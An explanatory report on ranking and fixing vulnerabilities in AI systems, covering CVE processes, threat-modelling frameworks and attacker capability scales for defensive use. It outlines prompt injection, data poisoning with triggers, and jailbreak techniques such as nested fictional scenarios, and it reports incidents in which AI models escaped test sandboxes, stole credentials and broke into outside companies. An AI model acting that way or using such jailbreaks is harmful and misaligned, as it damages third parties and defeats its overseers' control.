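# Ranking and Fixing Security Vulnerabilities in AI Systems: Threat Models, Severity Scores and Deadlines

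## How organisations manage vulnerabilities, and what an AI system adds

Vulnerability management is how an organisation finds, prioritises and addresses security weaknesses in its computer systems. A vulnerability here means a weakness that an attacker can use to cause harm the system's owner did not accept. The practice developed for ordinary software, where the weakness is usually a mistake in code or in a setting, and the supplier can usually correct it. Many organisations now also run systems that contain a trained AI model. Some weaknesses in these systems come from the model's behaviour rather than from a particular line of code, so an ordinary patch cannot remove them.

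### The path of an ordinary vulnerability

Suppose a researcher finds that a widely used web server returns any file on the machine when it receives a certain malformed request. CERT/CC, a coordination centre that helps researchers and suppliers handle such reports, lists the phases that follow discovery in *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*: reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. The researcher tells the supplier privately. The supplier confirms the problem, writes a patch (corrected code) and agrees a publication date with the researcher. On that date the supplier releases the patch and both publish advisories. CERT/CC concedes in *An Overview of the Coordination Process* that this is the ideal course, since some suppliers never answer and others dispute that the weakness is serious.

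The vulnerability also gets an identifier. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public catalogue that gives each recorded vulnerability its own number, and people often call the entries "CVEs". According to the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2025), many of the organisations that issue the numbers are the suppliers of the affected products. With a shared number, the supplier, the maker of a scanning tool and a customer's IT department can be sure they are discussing the same weakness.

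A published CVE usually receives a severity score. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Vulnerability Database, which typically lists new CVEs within an hour of publication. According to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, its staff then add a category of weakness, a machine-readable list of affected products and, where the record lacks one, a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Scanning tools can match the product list against the software an organisation runs.

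Until April 2026, NIST aimed to do this for every CVE. NIST (2026) explained that it stopped because submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and it could not keep up despite completing a record of nearly 42,000 entries in 2025. It now prioritises CVEs in software that the federal government uses, CVEs in certain critical software, and anything in the KEV catalogue, the US government's list of vulnerabilities that attackers have already used. The remaining CVEs still appear in the database, labelled "lowest priority". An organisation that relied on NIST to do the first sorting must now do more of it itself, or trust the score that the supplier gave its own product.

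Customers then have to install the patch. Souppaya and Scarfone's *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (2022) describes their work as knowing which vulnerabilities affect their own equipment, planning a response, carrying it out, verifying it, and continuing to monitor. Verification means confirming that the patch is present and has taken effect, which may require a restart. Monitoring catches later reversals, such as a restored backup that brings the old version back. CERT/CC considers remediation to have missed its goal if a significant share of the vulnerable copies remains unfixed.

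### Why organisations must choose

Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a dataset built on the CVE records, shows 106,057 new CVEs from January to November 2026, or about 318 a day, compared with an average of about 131 a day in 2025. The rate rose steeply during the year, to about 574 a day in November (17,223 in total). In February, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a non-profit association, had a median forecast of 59,427 for all of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026).

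Much of the rise comes from AI tools that search for flaws. Mozilla used Anthropic's models to find and fix 271 bugs for a single release of its Firefox browser, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). The count has also risen because some cataloguers have been adding old records. Each organisation, however, has to deal only with the CVEs in products it runs.

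Even so, few organisations could patch everything that applies to them. In *200 new CVEs a day and no realistic way to patch them* (2026), a Help Net Security interview, Ryan Dewhurst, head of the threat-intelligence firm KEVIntel, called it practically impossible to patch even the vulnerabilities in the top two CVSS bands, "high" and "critical". He was referring to a total of about 200 new CVEs a day. By November, according to Epoch AI's figures, there were more than 260 a day in the high and critical bands alone. Factors other than volume also delay patching. Souppaya and Scarfone mention suppliers that have ended support, equipment that staff can restart only in a monthly maintenance window, and regulated devices whose manufacturer must test and certify each update.

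Attackers use only a small part of what researchers find. Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the KEV catalogue showed no rise in exploited vulnerabilities to match the surge in recorded ones. In the same article, an adviser at the security firm Recorded Future put the average time attackers needed to exploit a vulnerability at 24 hours in 2026, down from 72 hours a year earlier. Security teams can therefore leave most vulnerabilities for later, but they have very little time to identify the few that are urgent.

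### Severity and priority, remediation and mitigation

Severity is how much harm a vulnerability could do if someone used it, judged apart from any one organisation's circumstances. Priority is the order in which an organisation deals with its vulnerabilities, given how exposed they are, how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do. The web server flaw above might score 9 out of 10 for every organisation, but a company that runs the server only on an isolated test machine can leave that flaw for the next routine update and should first fix a flaw scoring 7 on its payment site. Two other systems help organisations set priorities. EPSS estimates the probability that attackers will use a given CVE in the next 30 days, and SSVC replaces the numerical score with a decision table.

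Remediation removes a vulnerability, while mitigation leaves it in place but makes an attack less likely or less harmful. Installing the patch on the web server is remediation. A firewall rule that blocks the malformed request is mitigation, because an attacker who gets round the rule can still exploit the faulty code. Security staff call such a rule a virtual patch, and Dewhurst recommends it only as a temporary measure. Documents differ in how they use these terms. Souppaya and Scarfone use "mitigate" for both actions, so it may be unclear whether a requirement to "mitigate within 14 days" means installing a patch. An owner can also record a vulnerability and decide to leave all or part of it unfixed, which makes it an accepted vulnerability.

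Mitigation in ordinary software is mostly a temporary measure until a patch arrives, but with a trained model it may be the only option for a long time because of how such a system is built.

### The parts of an AI system

Most deployed AI systems consist of one or more models inside many layers of ordinary software, as Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*. For example, a company assistant might answer staff questions from internal documents and send email. The model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output. The developer set them by training the model on text, called the training data. Serving software loads the weights, receives questions and returns answers. The system prompt is a standing instruction that the company places before every conversation. A search step adds retrieved documents to the model's input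 so that it can answer from them. Tools let the model act, here by sending email, and permissions limit what each tool may access.

An AI system can have two kinds of vulnerability. A conventional flaw is an error in code or configuration that a patch or a changed setting removes. A model-level flaw comes from how the trained model behaves, so there is no single faulty line of code to correct.

| Part | Example of a conventional flaw | Connection with model-level flaws |
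|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | The weights file sits in a folder open to the public | The flaws are here, spread across the numbers |
| Serving software | A missing login check lets strangers send requests | None of its own |
| System prompt | Someone has pasted a password into it | The model may disregard it under pressure from other text |
| Retrieved documents | The search step ignores who may read which file | They can carry an attacker's instructions to the model |
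| Tools and permissions | The email tool can also delete mailboxes | They determine how much harm a misled model can do |
| Training data | Outsiders can edit the data store | Harmful or private text in it can shape the weights |

Any part of an AI system can have a conventional flaw. Model-level flaws are in the weights, but other parts can give an attacker a way in, be the source of the flaw or determine its consequences. Changing those parts can therefore block an attack without fixing the model. If a hostile document makes the assistant forward confidential mail, deleting the document ends that attack, but the model is just as likely to follow instructions in the next one. Removing the email tool doesn't change the model's behaviour either, but it prevents that attack from sending anything out.

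Sinha and colleagues observe that common vulnerabilities in ordinary software tend to come from specific, isolated mistakes, while many of the best-known vulnerabilities in AI systems have no known fix. Their example is the adversarial image, a picture altered so that a classifier mislabels it. Researchers have worked on this problem for over a decade with little progress. Retraining can make a particular failure rarer, which mitigates the vulnerability but does not patch it. Sinha and colleagues compare the situation with Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors that specialists consider unpatchable in general. The industry handles Spectre by blocking known attacks and adding layers of defence. Organisations can therefore borrow some established practice from conventional security, though it comes from exceptional cases rather than routine work.

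### The main attacks on AI systems

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, such as an email or a web page, to make the model follow them. This works because a language model receives its instructions and the data it processes as one stream of text, and cannot reliably tell them apart.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but often the victim in prompt injection.

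Data poisoning happens before the model is in use. The attacker adds or alters training examples so that the finished model misbehaves, sometimes only when a chosen trigger phrase appears. Cleaning the data afterwards does not repair a model already trained on it.

In training-data extraction, an attacker queries a trained model until it outputs passages it memorised during training. These may include personal details or passwords that the developer never meant to publish.

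Model theft means obtaining a working copy of somebody else's model. A thief can copy the weights file, usually through a conventional flaw or with an insider's help. A thief can also send the model many questions and train an imitation on the answers.

### Rules, standards and guidance

A security framework is a published set of controls, rules or guidance that an organisation follows or that auditors check it against. Some frameworks are more binding than others, and a framework's wording does not reliably show how binding it is.

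A binding rule comes from a body with legal authority over the organisation. BOD 26-04, the June 2026 directive that sets patching deadlines, binds US federal civilian agencies, but a private company may copy it or ignore it. A standard is a specification that a recognised body publishes so that different organisations can work in the same way. An example is ISO/IEC 30111, an international standard on handling vulnerabilities and the basis for CERT/CC's phases. A standard becomes legally binding when a law, a regulator or a contract requires it. Voluntary guidance is advice, such as the research institute RAND's *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), which helps users choose safeguards and does not aim to replace compliance frameworks.

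The word "must" can appear in voluntary frameworks as well as binding ones. The CVE Program is voluntary, yet its rules for organisations that issue identifiers use MUST for mandatory actions, SHOULD for recommended ones and MAY for discretionary ones. An organisation that seriously or repeatedly breaks these rules can lose its right to issue identifiers. A reader therefore needs to know whom a framework's deadline binds and what happens if they miss it.

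### The order of the work

For ordinary software the routine can begin when a new CVE arrives. An AI assistant needs an earlier start, because no public catalogue will list the weaknesses in one company's own system prompt, documents and tool permissions. The work then runs in this order:

1. Model the threats. The team writes down who might attack, what they want, what they can do and by which routes.
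2. Decide what counts as a vulnerability. Testers can make almost any model say something odd, and only some of those results give an attacker a way to cause harm.
3. Rank the vulnerabilities, conventional and model-level, in one list.
4. Set a deadline for each, starting with any that a binding rule imposes.
5. Fix or contain. Conventional flaws get a patch or a changed setting. Model-level flaws mostly get mitigation, and the owner records whatever risk remains as accepted.
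6. Check the result. For a patch, this means confirming that the corrected version is running. For a model-level flaw, the team repeats the attack many times, with variations, and counts how often it still succeeds.

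## Modelling the threats: attackers, assets and routes of attack

A threat model is a written account of attackers and their routes. It comes before ranking because a flaw matters more when it lies on a route that a likely attacker would take to something valuable. Two organisations that run the same software in the same way can therefore rank the same flaw differently if they expect different attackers.

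### The steps

According to *AI Threats*, a textbook chapter from No Starch Press, threat modelling typically starts with the system's boundaries and its assets, meaning anything of value that needs protection. For the company assistant described earlier, the assets include the internal documents, the passwords its software uses to reach them, and the ability to send email in the company's name.

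The team then draws how data flows from an employee's browser to the serving software, from there to the search step and the model, and from the model to the email tool. On the same diagram, it marks the trust boundaries, where data passes between parts that deserve different amounts of trust. The chapter's example assigns low trust to the user's browser, medium trust to the interface that receives requests, and high trust to the database and model because the owner controls them. This suits a language model less well than ordinary software, because a stranger's email may sit in the company's own database and become part of the model's input when the search step retrieves it. A team should therefore mark who can write each piece of text as well as where it is stored.

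The team then lists the attackers and what each can do. An outsider can email any employee but has no login. A curious employee has a login but no right to see colleagues' salaries. A criminal group may have bought a stolen password. Each starts from a different point on the diagram, and the team traces the routes from there. The outsider might send an email containing hidden instructions, wait for the assistant to retrieve it, and have the assistant forward a confidential file. This works only if the search step covers incoming mail, the model follows the instructions and the email tool accepts outside addresses, so the team can block the route by preventing any one of the three.

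Finally, the team records its assumptions. For example, if the email tool can send only to company addresses, the outsider gets nothing by this route, and the team can rank the prompt injection lower. If a colleague later allows outside addresses, that ranking becomes wrong even though the model hasn't changed.

### STRIDE

Microsoft engineers devised STRIDE in 1999, and it remains one of the best-known general methods. Its name comes from the initials of six kinds of threat. The team checks each part of the diagram, and each flow that crosses a trust boundary, against all six.

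| Threat | Meaning | Example in the company assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Posing as someone else | An outsider logs in with a stolen staff password |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | A contractor edits a document that the assistant relies on |
| Repudiation | Denying an action when no record can prove it | The log omits which user asked for an email |
| Information disclosure | Revealing data to the wrong person | The assistant quotes a salary file to a junior employee |
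| Denial of service | Making the system unavailable | A flood of very long questions blocks everyone else |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights one should not have | A user with read-only access gets the assistant to send email |

STRIDE produces a fairly complete list of what could go wrong, and a team can use it without knowing much about AI. But its six categories describe effects, so they give little help in working out how an attacker would achieve those effects against a model. A single prompt injection can involve tampering, information disclosure and elevation of privilege. STRIDE also doesn't measure the attacker's means, and a team that uses nothing else will have a long list of threats with no way to rank them.

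### ATLAS and MAESTRO

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. In *SAFE-AI*, Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) say its entries come from real attacks and from demonstrations by security researchers and red teams (testers who attack a system with its owner's permission). ATLAS groups the techniques by tactic, meaning the attacker's aim at each stage of an attack, such as reconnaissance, initial access or exfiltration (getting data out). A team modelling threats goes through the stages and works out which techniques could be used against its own system.

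According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the September 2025 version of ATLAS had 15 tactics and 66 techniques, and it introduced a maturity rating for the evidence behind each technique. A rating of "feasible" means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report that a project with companies including Microsoft and JPMorganChase has since contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, and that MITRE now updates ATLAS every month. They also describe a filter that sorts techniques by maturity, which a team can use as a rough first guide to likelihood when it ranks routes of attack.

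MITRE (2026) used the ATLAS catalogue to study OpenClaw, an open-source agent (a system in which a model plans and acts through tools with little supervision). It matched attack behaviour to catalogue entries, drew the sequence of steps, and identified "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. A flaw that permits a chokepoint technique deserves higher priority than its severity alone suggests, because fixing it can interrupt several attacks.

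Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) compared frameworks in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* and marked ATLAS "no" for harmful content, for systems with several agents or tools, and for models that handle images and sound as well as text. The comparison favours Cisco's own framework, which scores "yes" in every row. The verdict on agents and tools was doubtful even then, since MITRE had added techniques for agents that September. The gap on harmful content matters most to a company whose main worry is what users might get a public chatbot to write. ATLAS also leaves each organisation to decide which attackers it faces and how much harm an attack would do. Because ATLAS deals with deliberate attacks, a team has to add accidental harm itself, as Kressel and colleagues recommend.

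The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, offers MAESTRO for systems in which several agents work together. As No Starch Press describes it, a team examines seven layers:

1. the foundation model
2. data operations, including stored documents and prompts
3. agent frameworks, which determine how agents plan and use tools
4. deployment infrastructure
5. evaluation and observability, meaning monitoring and logs
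6. security and compliance, which cuts across all the others
7. the agent ecosystem of people, other agents and outside services.

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common security risks, applied MAESTRO to the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools and data. The resulting diagram numbers the threats at each layer, including manipulated search results in the data layer, attackers impersonating a client program in the framework layer, and rogue servers posing as legitimate ones in the ecosystem layer. The OWASP researchers prioritised these threats because they affect the protocol's most sensitive functions and because many could spread from one layer to another. MAESTRO's main advantage over reviewing one component at a time is that it helps teams find threats that cross layers. Teams still need another way to judge who could carry out each threat.

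### Starting from the assets

A team using ATLAS takes one attack at a time, fits each step to its own product and looks for vulnerabilities that would permit that step. In *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025), the Intel researchers Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid consider this too slow for a field where new attacks appear constantly. It also fails when a company uses a supplier's model, because the company cannot inspect the systems in which the supplier built it. The researchers propose analysing the product once, starting with its assets.

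They distinguish eight types of asset: inputs, outputs, details about outputs (such as confidence scores), datasets, model parameters, hyperparameters (settings for the model's design, its data and its training), the criteria for validating or monitoring the model, and the results of that validation or monitoring. For each asset, the team records which of nine capabilities an attacker could have. Four involve reading the asset. An attacker may see all of it, see part of it, infer its properties indirectly, or only observe when the system uses it. Another four involve writing to the asset. An attacker may change anything in it, make limited changes, influence it indirectly, or contribute to it, which means adding data without being able to read the rest. The ninth is withholding the asset from its users.

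The ability to contribute content matters little in most ordinary software but a great deal in AI systems. An attacker who controls one tool's description can carry out prompt injection by adding text to the model's prompt, even without seeing the user's question.

The pairs of assets and capabilities form what the method calls the adversary's footprint, *F*. Each known attack *a* has a set of minimum requirements, *R(a)*. The attack is in scope under this condition:

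*for every requirement r in R(a), some capability in F satisfies r*

An attacker meets a requirement if they have the required capability, or a stronger one, over the same asset. Suppose an attacker wants to plant a backdoor that makes an advert-screening classifier approve any image containing a certain pattern. The attacker must be able to contribute to the training data and, later, to make limited changes to the images submitted for screening. Someone who poisons the data but cannot buy advertising space meets only the first requirement, so the attack fails. When researchers publish a new attack, the team writes down its requirements and compares them with the footprint it already has. For a supplier's model, the team records what an attacker might already have done to the model and gives reasons, such as the supplier's reputation or records of the model's origin.

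The procedure yields a list of attacks in scope, with the routes that permit them, and a list of attacks out of scope, with reasons. It does not rank the attacks in scope. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues illustrate it with a document-search system and a coding agent, but do not test it against other methods. In the document-search system, they identified the filter around the language model as the weak point and directed mitigation there. They also recommend combining their approach with ATLAS, which makes sense because the procedure needs attacks as input.

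### How capable the attacker is

To rank the routes of attack, a team needs to estimate what the attacker is capable of. AI developers now commonly refer to the scale in RAND (2024), a report on protecting model weights from theft. The scale has five operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5, and each level includes the abilities of those below it. The figures here follow the summary by No Starch Press.

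| Level | Typical operation | People and time | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person, several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced people, several months | $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operation by a leading state agency | 100 people, one year | $10 million |
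| OC5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion |

The five security levels, SL1 to SL5, match this scale. For example, a system at SL3 can probably stop an OC3 operation but probably not an OC4 one.

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 routes to a model's weights, from unpatched software to bribery and military takeover. With the experts' help, it scored each route from 1 to 5 for each attacker level, based on how likely one operation would be to succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. Repeated attempts raise the risk. With 20 independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, attackers would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of succeeding at least once. A team should therefore consider how many attackers of each kind it expects as well as how capable they are.

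Eight of the 38 routes scored 1, the lowest mark, for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5. A company can put flaws that depend on those routes near the bottom of its list only if it plans to resist criminals but not states. The scores for state attackers are less reliable than those for criminals, because the experts agreed much less about them. The experts did agree that the feasibility of AI-specific routes was highly uncertain. RAND's list covers only theft of the weights, so it leaves out data poisoning and any prompt injection that does not lead to running code.

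The routes of attack depend on the asset. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended the scale to the techniques and know-how behind a model. They found 44 routes, and their experts rated human ones, such as an employee's careless conversation, as highly feasible even for amateurs. A developer might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its know-how. Developers therefore need to decide which attacker to plan for separately for each asset, because a single choice for the whole company will usually be wrong for some of them.

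### The SL5 threat model

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that works with AI developers and security specialists, is turning RAND's top security level into a detailed standard. It published a preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March. The draft mainly addresses OC5 operations, in which the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge spend years and up to $1 billion. It is meant mainly for developers close to automating AI research, whose models a rival state would have strong reasons to steal or sabotage.

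The draft covers more assets than RAND's 2024 report. Besides the weights of the most capable models, it includes research and software that would help a rival build similar models, inputs that an attacker could poison, and outputs that an attacker could use to train an imitation. The aim is to keep these assets intact and available as well as secret. A developer that fears only theft of weights and cryptographic keys needs a different subset of the building requirements from one that also fears sabotage.

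Few organisations need this threat model, and none can yet fully defend against the attackers it describes. According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice at leading AI developers falls short of SL5. A retailer that adopted the model for a customer-service chatbot would spend money defending against spies who have no interest in the chatbot, and might neglect fraudsters who want to exploit it.

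### The model as a source of harm

Thiergart and colleagues also treat a misaligned or compromised model as a kind of insider threat, although their draft has no specific mitigations for it yet. Events in 2026 support including this threat. In September, the AI developer Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, took credentials from a computer that installed it, and used them to enter a security company's database.

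In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. In September, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had misread evidence that their targets were real. When its researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs of a real environment, the model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks. A threat model should therefore list the AI model among the possible causes of harm even if nobody believes it has hostile aims, and should record which systems the AI model could reach if a barrier failed.

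### One flaw under two threat models

Suppose an AI developer has an internal tool that loads a model's weights for researchers' experiments. The tool fails to check file names properly, so anyone with a staff login can download any file the tool can read, including the weights. Outsiders cannot reach the tool from the internet. The developer has also found a flaw in its public billing site that exposes customers' payment details, and its engineers have time to fix only one flaw this week.

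| | Criminal-attacker model | State-attacker model |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | OC2 professional | OC4 or OC5 operation |
| Wants | Quick money | The weights |
| Assumed starting point | The public internet | A staff account, stolen or recruited |
| Likely route | Billing site to payment details | Staff account to serving tool to weights |
| Fix first | Billing site | Serving tool |

Under the criminal model, the login requirement and the internal network keep the attacker away from the serving tool, and the billing site offers a faster profit, so the tool's flaw can wait for the next routine update. Under the state model, the login gives little protection, since RAND's routes include bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job at the company. The flaw is then close to the last step before theft, so the developer should fix it first. While engineers prepare the patch, they can limit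 outgoing transfers and search the logs for unusually large downloads, because the weights of a leading model take up terabytes and are hard to move unnoticed.

The flaw's severity is the same in both columns, but the attacker's starting point and the value placed on the weights differ, and small changes in either can reverse the order. RAND puts disgruntled employees in OC3 together with crime syndicates, and an employee already has a login. If the developer's "criminal" model extends to OC3, and an insider could sell the weights, the serving tool may come first in the criminal column too. If the tool holds only models the developer has already made public, even a state gains nothing by stealing them. The word "criminals" in a threat model is therefore too vague to rank by unless the team adds a capacity level and names the asset.

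### Whether threat models stay accurate

A common objection to threat modelling is that teams write a threat model once, to satisfy an auditor or a customer, and then ignore it. *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), by the consultancy Thoughtworks, lends this some support. It reports that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or treat them as a box to tick, though this is an impression from the firm's own work, without figures.

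Anthropic's incidents are firmer evidence that a false assumption can survive for months. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew that the test machines could reach the internet. The earliest of the four incidents dates from January 2026, but Anthropic found the first cases only in July. It began looking because OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment. The two victims Anthropic had managed to contact by then had noticed nothing. Checking every network path before the tests, or watching the logs during them, would have helped reveal the mistake sooner. Anthropic concluded that it must change how it models such threats, because it had been easy to regard a test with purely fictional targets as low-risk. One developer's experience cannot show how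 common the problem is.

Correcting the network setting would have fixed only part of the threat model. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions there too.

Assumptions about attackers also go out of date. RAND's levels, which date from 2024, measure an operation in people, time and money. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a single model scanned about 9,000 targets and used basic, well-known techniques to break into a company. It was running without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on released models. An amateur with a comparable model could probably do more than the OC1 description covers, so a team that dismissed a route as too laborious for amateurs should reconsider it.

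The objection is a good reason to keep a threat model up to date, but it doesn't justify ranking flaws without one. A team with no threat model still relies on assumptions about attackers and barriers, but has no list of them to check. For the serving tool, the team could try to connect from outside the company every week, and check which files the tool can read whenever its permissions change. It could review the attackers and routes when the system gains a new tool, when a monthly ATLAS release adds a relevant technique, or when another company reports an incident. It should also record the assumption behind each decision to move a flaw down the list. Then, if a test shows that outsiders can reach the serving tool, the team can immediately find the flaws it needs to rank again.

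## Deciding which findings count as vulnerabilities

Once a team has a threat model, it can test its system and decide which findings to list as vulnerabilities. It has less control over which findings get the CVE identifiers that many scanning tools and patching deadlines depend on.

### What a finding misses without a CVE

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) maintains the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* lists three requirements for entry: a CVE identifier, reliable evidence that attackers have used the vulnerability, and a clear action for the affected organisation to take. A jailbreak without a CVE identifier therefore cannot enter the catalogue, however often criminals use it.

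Most model-level flaws would not qualify for CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities even if they had an identifier. CISA counts a flaw as exploited when someone has run malicious code on a system without the owner's permission, but an email that persuades an assistant to forward a file may contain only ordinary sentences. The requirement for a clear remediation action is a bigger obstacle. CISA wrote its conditions under an earlier directive, BOD 22-01, which expected agencies to install the supplier's update or, if the product could not be updated, to remove it from the network. All language models are open to prompt injection, but few organisations would remove them all for that reason.

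CISA (2026) issued BOD 26-04 on 10 June to make federal agencies fix high-risk vulnerabilities quickly and defer the rest. According to the security newsletter ENKVA's *CISA's BOD 26-04 rewrites the KEV patch clock* (2026), the deadline depends on whether the vulnerable equipment is publicly exposed, whether the CVE is in the KEV catalogue, whether an attacker can automate every step, and how great the technical impact is. A finding with no CVE can never meet the KEV criterion, and a company policy that sets deadlines only for "critical CVEs" gives it no deadline at all.

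### The CVE Program's rules on AI

Under the CVE Program's current rules, in force since 25 August 2026, a vulnerability is a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, which means reading data, changing it or putting the system out of action. The definition also covers conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy, such as a company's AI assistant showing a junior employee the salary file against company policy. Behaviour with no security impact should not count. If the assistant invents a holiday allowance, for example, that is a defect, but no attacker gains anything from it.

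The organisations that issue vulnerability identifiers must not refuse one solely because the affected product uses AI or runs in the cloud. They should also issue identifiers whether or not a fix exists, so a model-level flaw should not be excluded just because it has no patch.

A different rule makes most jailbreaks hard to catalogue as vulnerabilities. Getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation technique should not count as a vulnerability unless, for example, the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. A spam filter that misses one message therefore doesn't qualify. A model's trained refusals are similar, because developers know that some prompts will get past them. But a prompt that works on almost every model with almost no change in wording could be evidence that the refusals are fundamentally ineffective, and the rules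 don't specify how often a defence must fail before the exception applies.

The rules allow CVEs for vulnerabilities in services that run only on the supplier's computers, such as a hosted chatbot, and require a tag marking them as hosted-only. The tag is useful because customers have nothing to install. But an issuing organisation must not assign an identifier to a vulnerability that nobody intends to make public, so a developer that fixes a vulnerability in its own chatbot without disclosing it may leave no entry in the catalogue.

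Vulnerabilities are harder to count when many products use the same model. Suppose fifty companies build assistants on one model, and prompt injection makes all of them leak files. Each assistant should get its own CVE if there is a secure way to use the model, or if the issuing organisation is unsure whether there is one. Otherwise, a single CVE covers them all. A company can usually limit the leak by denying the model access to private files or outgoing email, so fifty CVEs seem the more natural result. Each would then describe an assistant that its maker can improve, and the weakness in the model would have no CVE of its own.

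### Prompt injections with a CVE and a jailbreak without one

A flaw in GitLab, a platform where programmers store and discuss code, let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue (a restricted discussion page). The flaw received a CVE, and GitLab fixed it in versions 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2, according to *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a listing by CIRCL, a Luxembourg incident-response centre.

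A 2026 case involved Strands Agents Tools, Amazon's collection of tools for building agents. According to GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a crafted prompt could bypass human approval of code and run any Python program on the agent's machine. Amazon issued the CVE itself and told users to upgrade to version 0.8.5. The upgrade blocks this bypass, but the model behind the agent may be as easy to mislead as before.

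In both records, CISA has added that there is no known exploitation, that an adversary cannot automate the attack, and that the technical impact is total. The last two assessments correspond to questions in BOD 26-04, so CISA has already done part of the ranking for any federal agency that runs either product.

CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (April 2025) describes a technique called "Inception", in which the user asks a model to imagine a fictional scenario and then a second scenario inside it, where the safety rules do not apply. Almost identical prompts worked on eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A second technique, asking the model how it should *not* reply to a request, worked on seven. CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks as low severity on their own, but thought the risk was higher because they worked on so many services.

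CERT/CC listed no CVE identifiers in its machine-readable record of the case and gave no reason. One developer, DeepSeek, replied that this was a "traditional jailbreak attack", not an architectural vulnerability, and that the supposed system prompt in the researcher's example was a hallucination. CERT/CC had nonetheless published the case as a vulnerability note, as it had done three months earlier with *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025). A respected coordination centre can therefore classify a finding as a vulnerability even when the CVE catalogue, which most tools read, omits it.

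The GitLab and Amazon flaws each affected a range of versions of one product, and an upgrade fixed them. Inception affected eight services, and customers had no version number to check. CERT/CC reported that suppliers had changed their services to block it, but similar attacks continued. OECD's *Researchers Bypass GPT-5 Safety with Echo Chamber Jailbreak* (2025) records that in August 2025 researchers at NeuralTrust got instructions for a petrol bomb from OpenAI's newer model, GPT-5, by using storytelling over several turns of conversation.

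### RAND's 31 classes

*A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, a RAND study by Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026), gives a more general account of why such flaws fit the catalogue badly. Most earlier lists, including ATLAS, start from what attackers do. The RAND researchers instead divided a generative AI system into components and looked for weaknesses in each: the training data, tokenisation (splitting text into units a model can process), the transformer layers that perform the main calculations, and the interfaces through which people and programs use the model.

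One paper identifies 31 classes of vulnerability. Most differ fundamentally from ordinary software flaws because they come from the mix of training data, the statistical nature of learning, or trade-offs in what training optimises. For instance, training a model to follow instructions closely may also make it more likely to follow an attacker's. Many classes can be only partly patched and can persist from one version of a model to the next.

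Alhajjar and colleagues judged that weaknesses in training data carry the greatest overall risk, because poisoned data can affect every system built on the resulting model. They also found major exposure where a running model takes in text: the context window (the text the model can consider at once), document retrieval, and the boundary between instructions and other content. The second finding is more immediately useful to a company that rents a model, because the company cannot inspect its supplier's training data but can control which documents its assistant retrieves.

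The researchers recommend tests that allow for randomness, which also matters when deciding whether a finding counts as a vulnerability. A model may leak a password once and not do it again when the tester retries. Suppliers often close a report about an ordinary program if nobody can reproduce the failure. With a model, a leak that occurs once in 200 attempts is still useful to an attacker who can keep trying. A team should therefore record how many attempts it made and how many succeeded, and should not dismiss a finding because a single retry failed.

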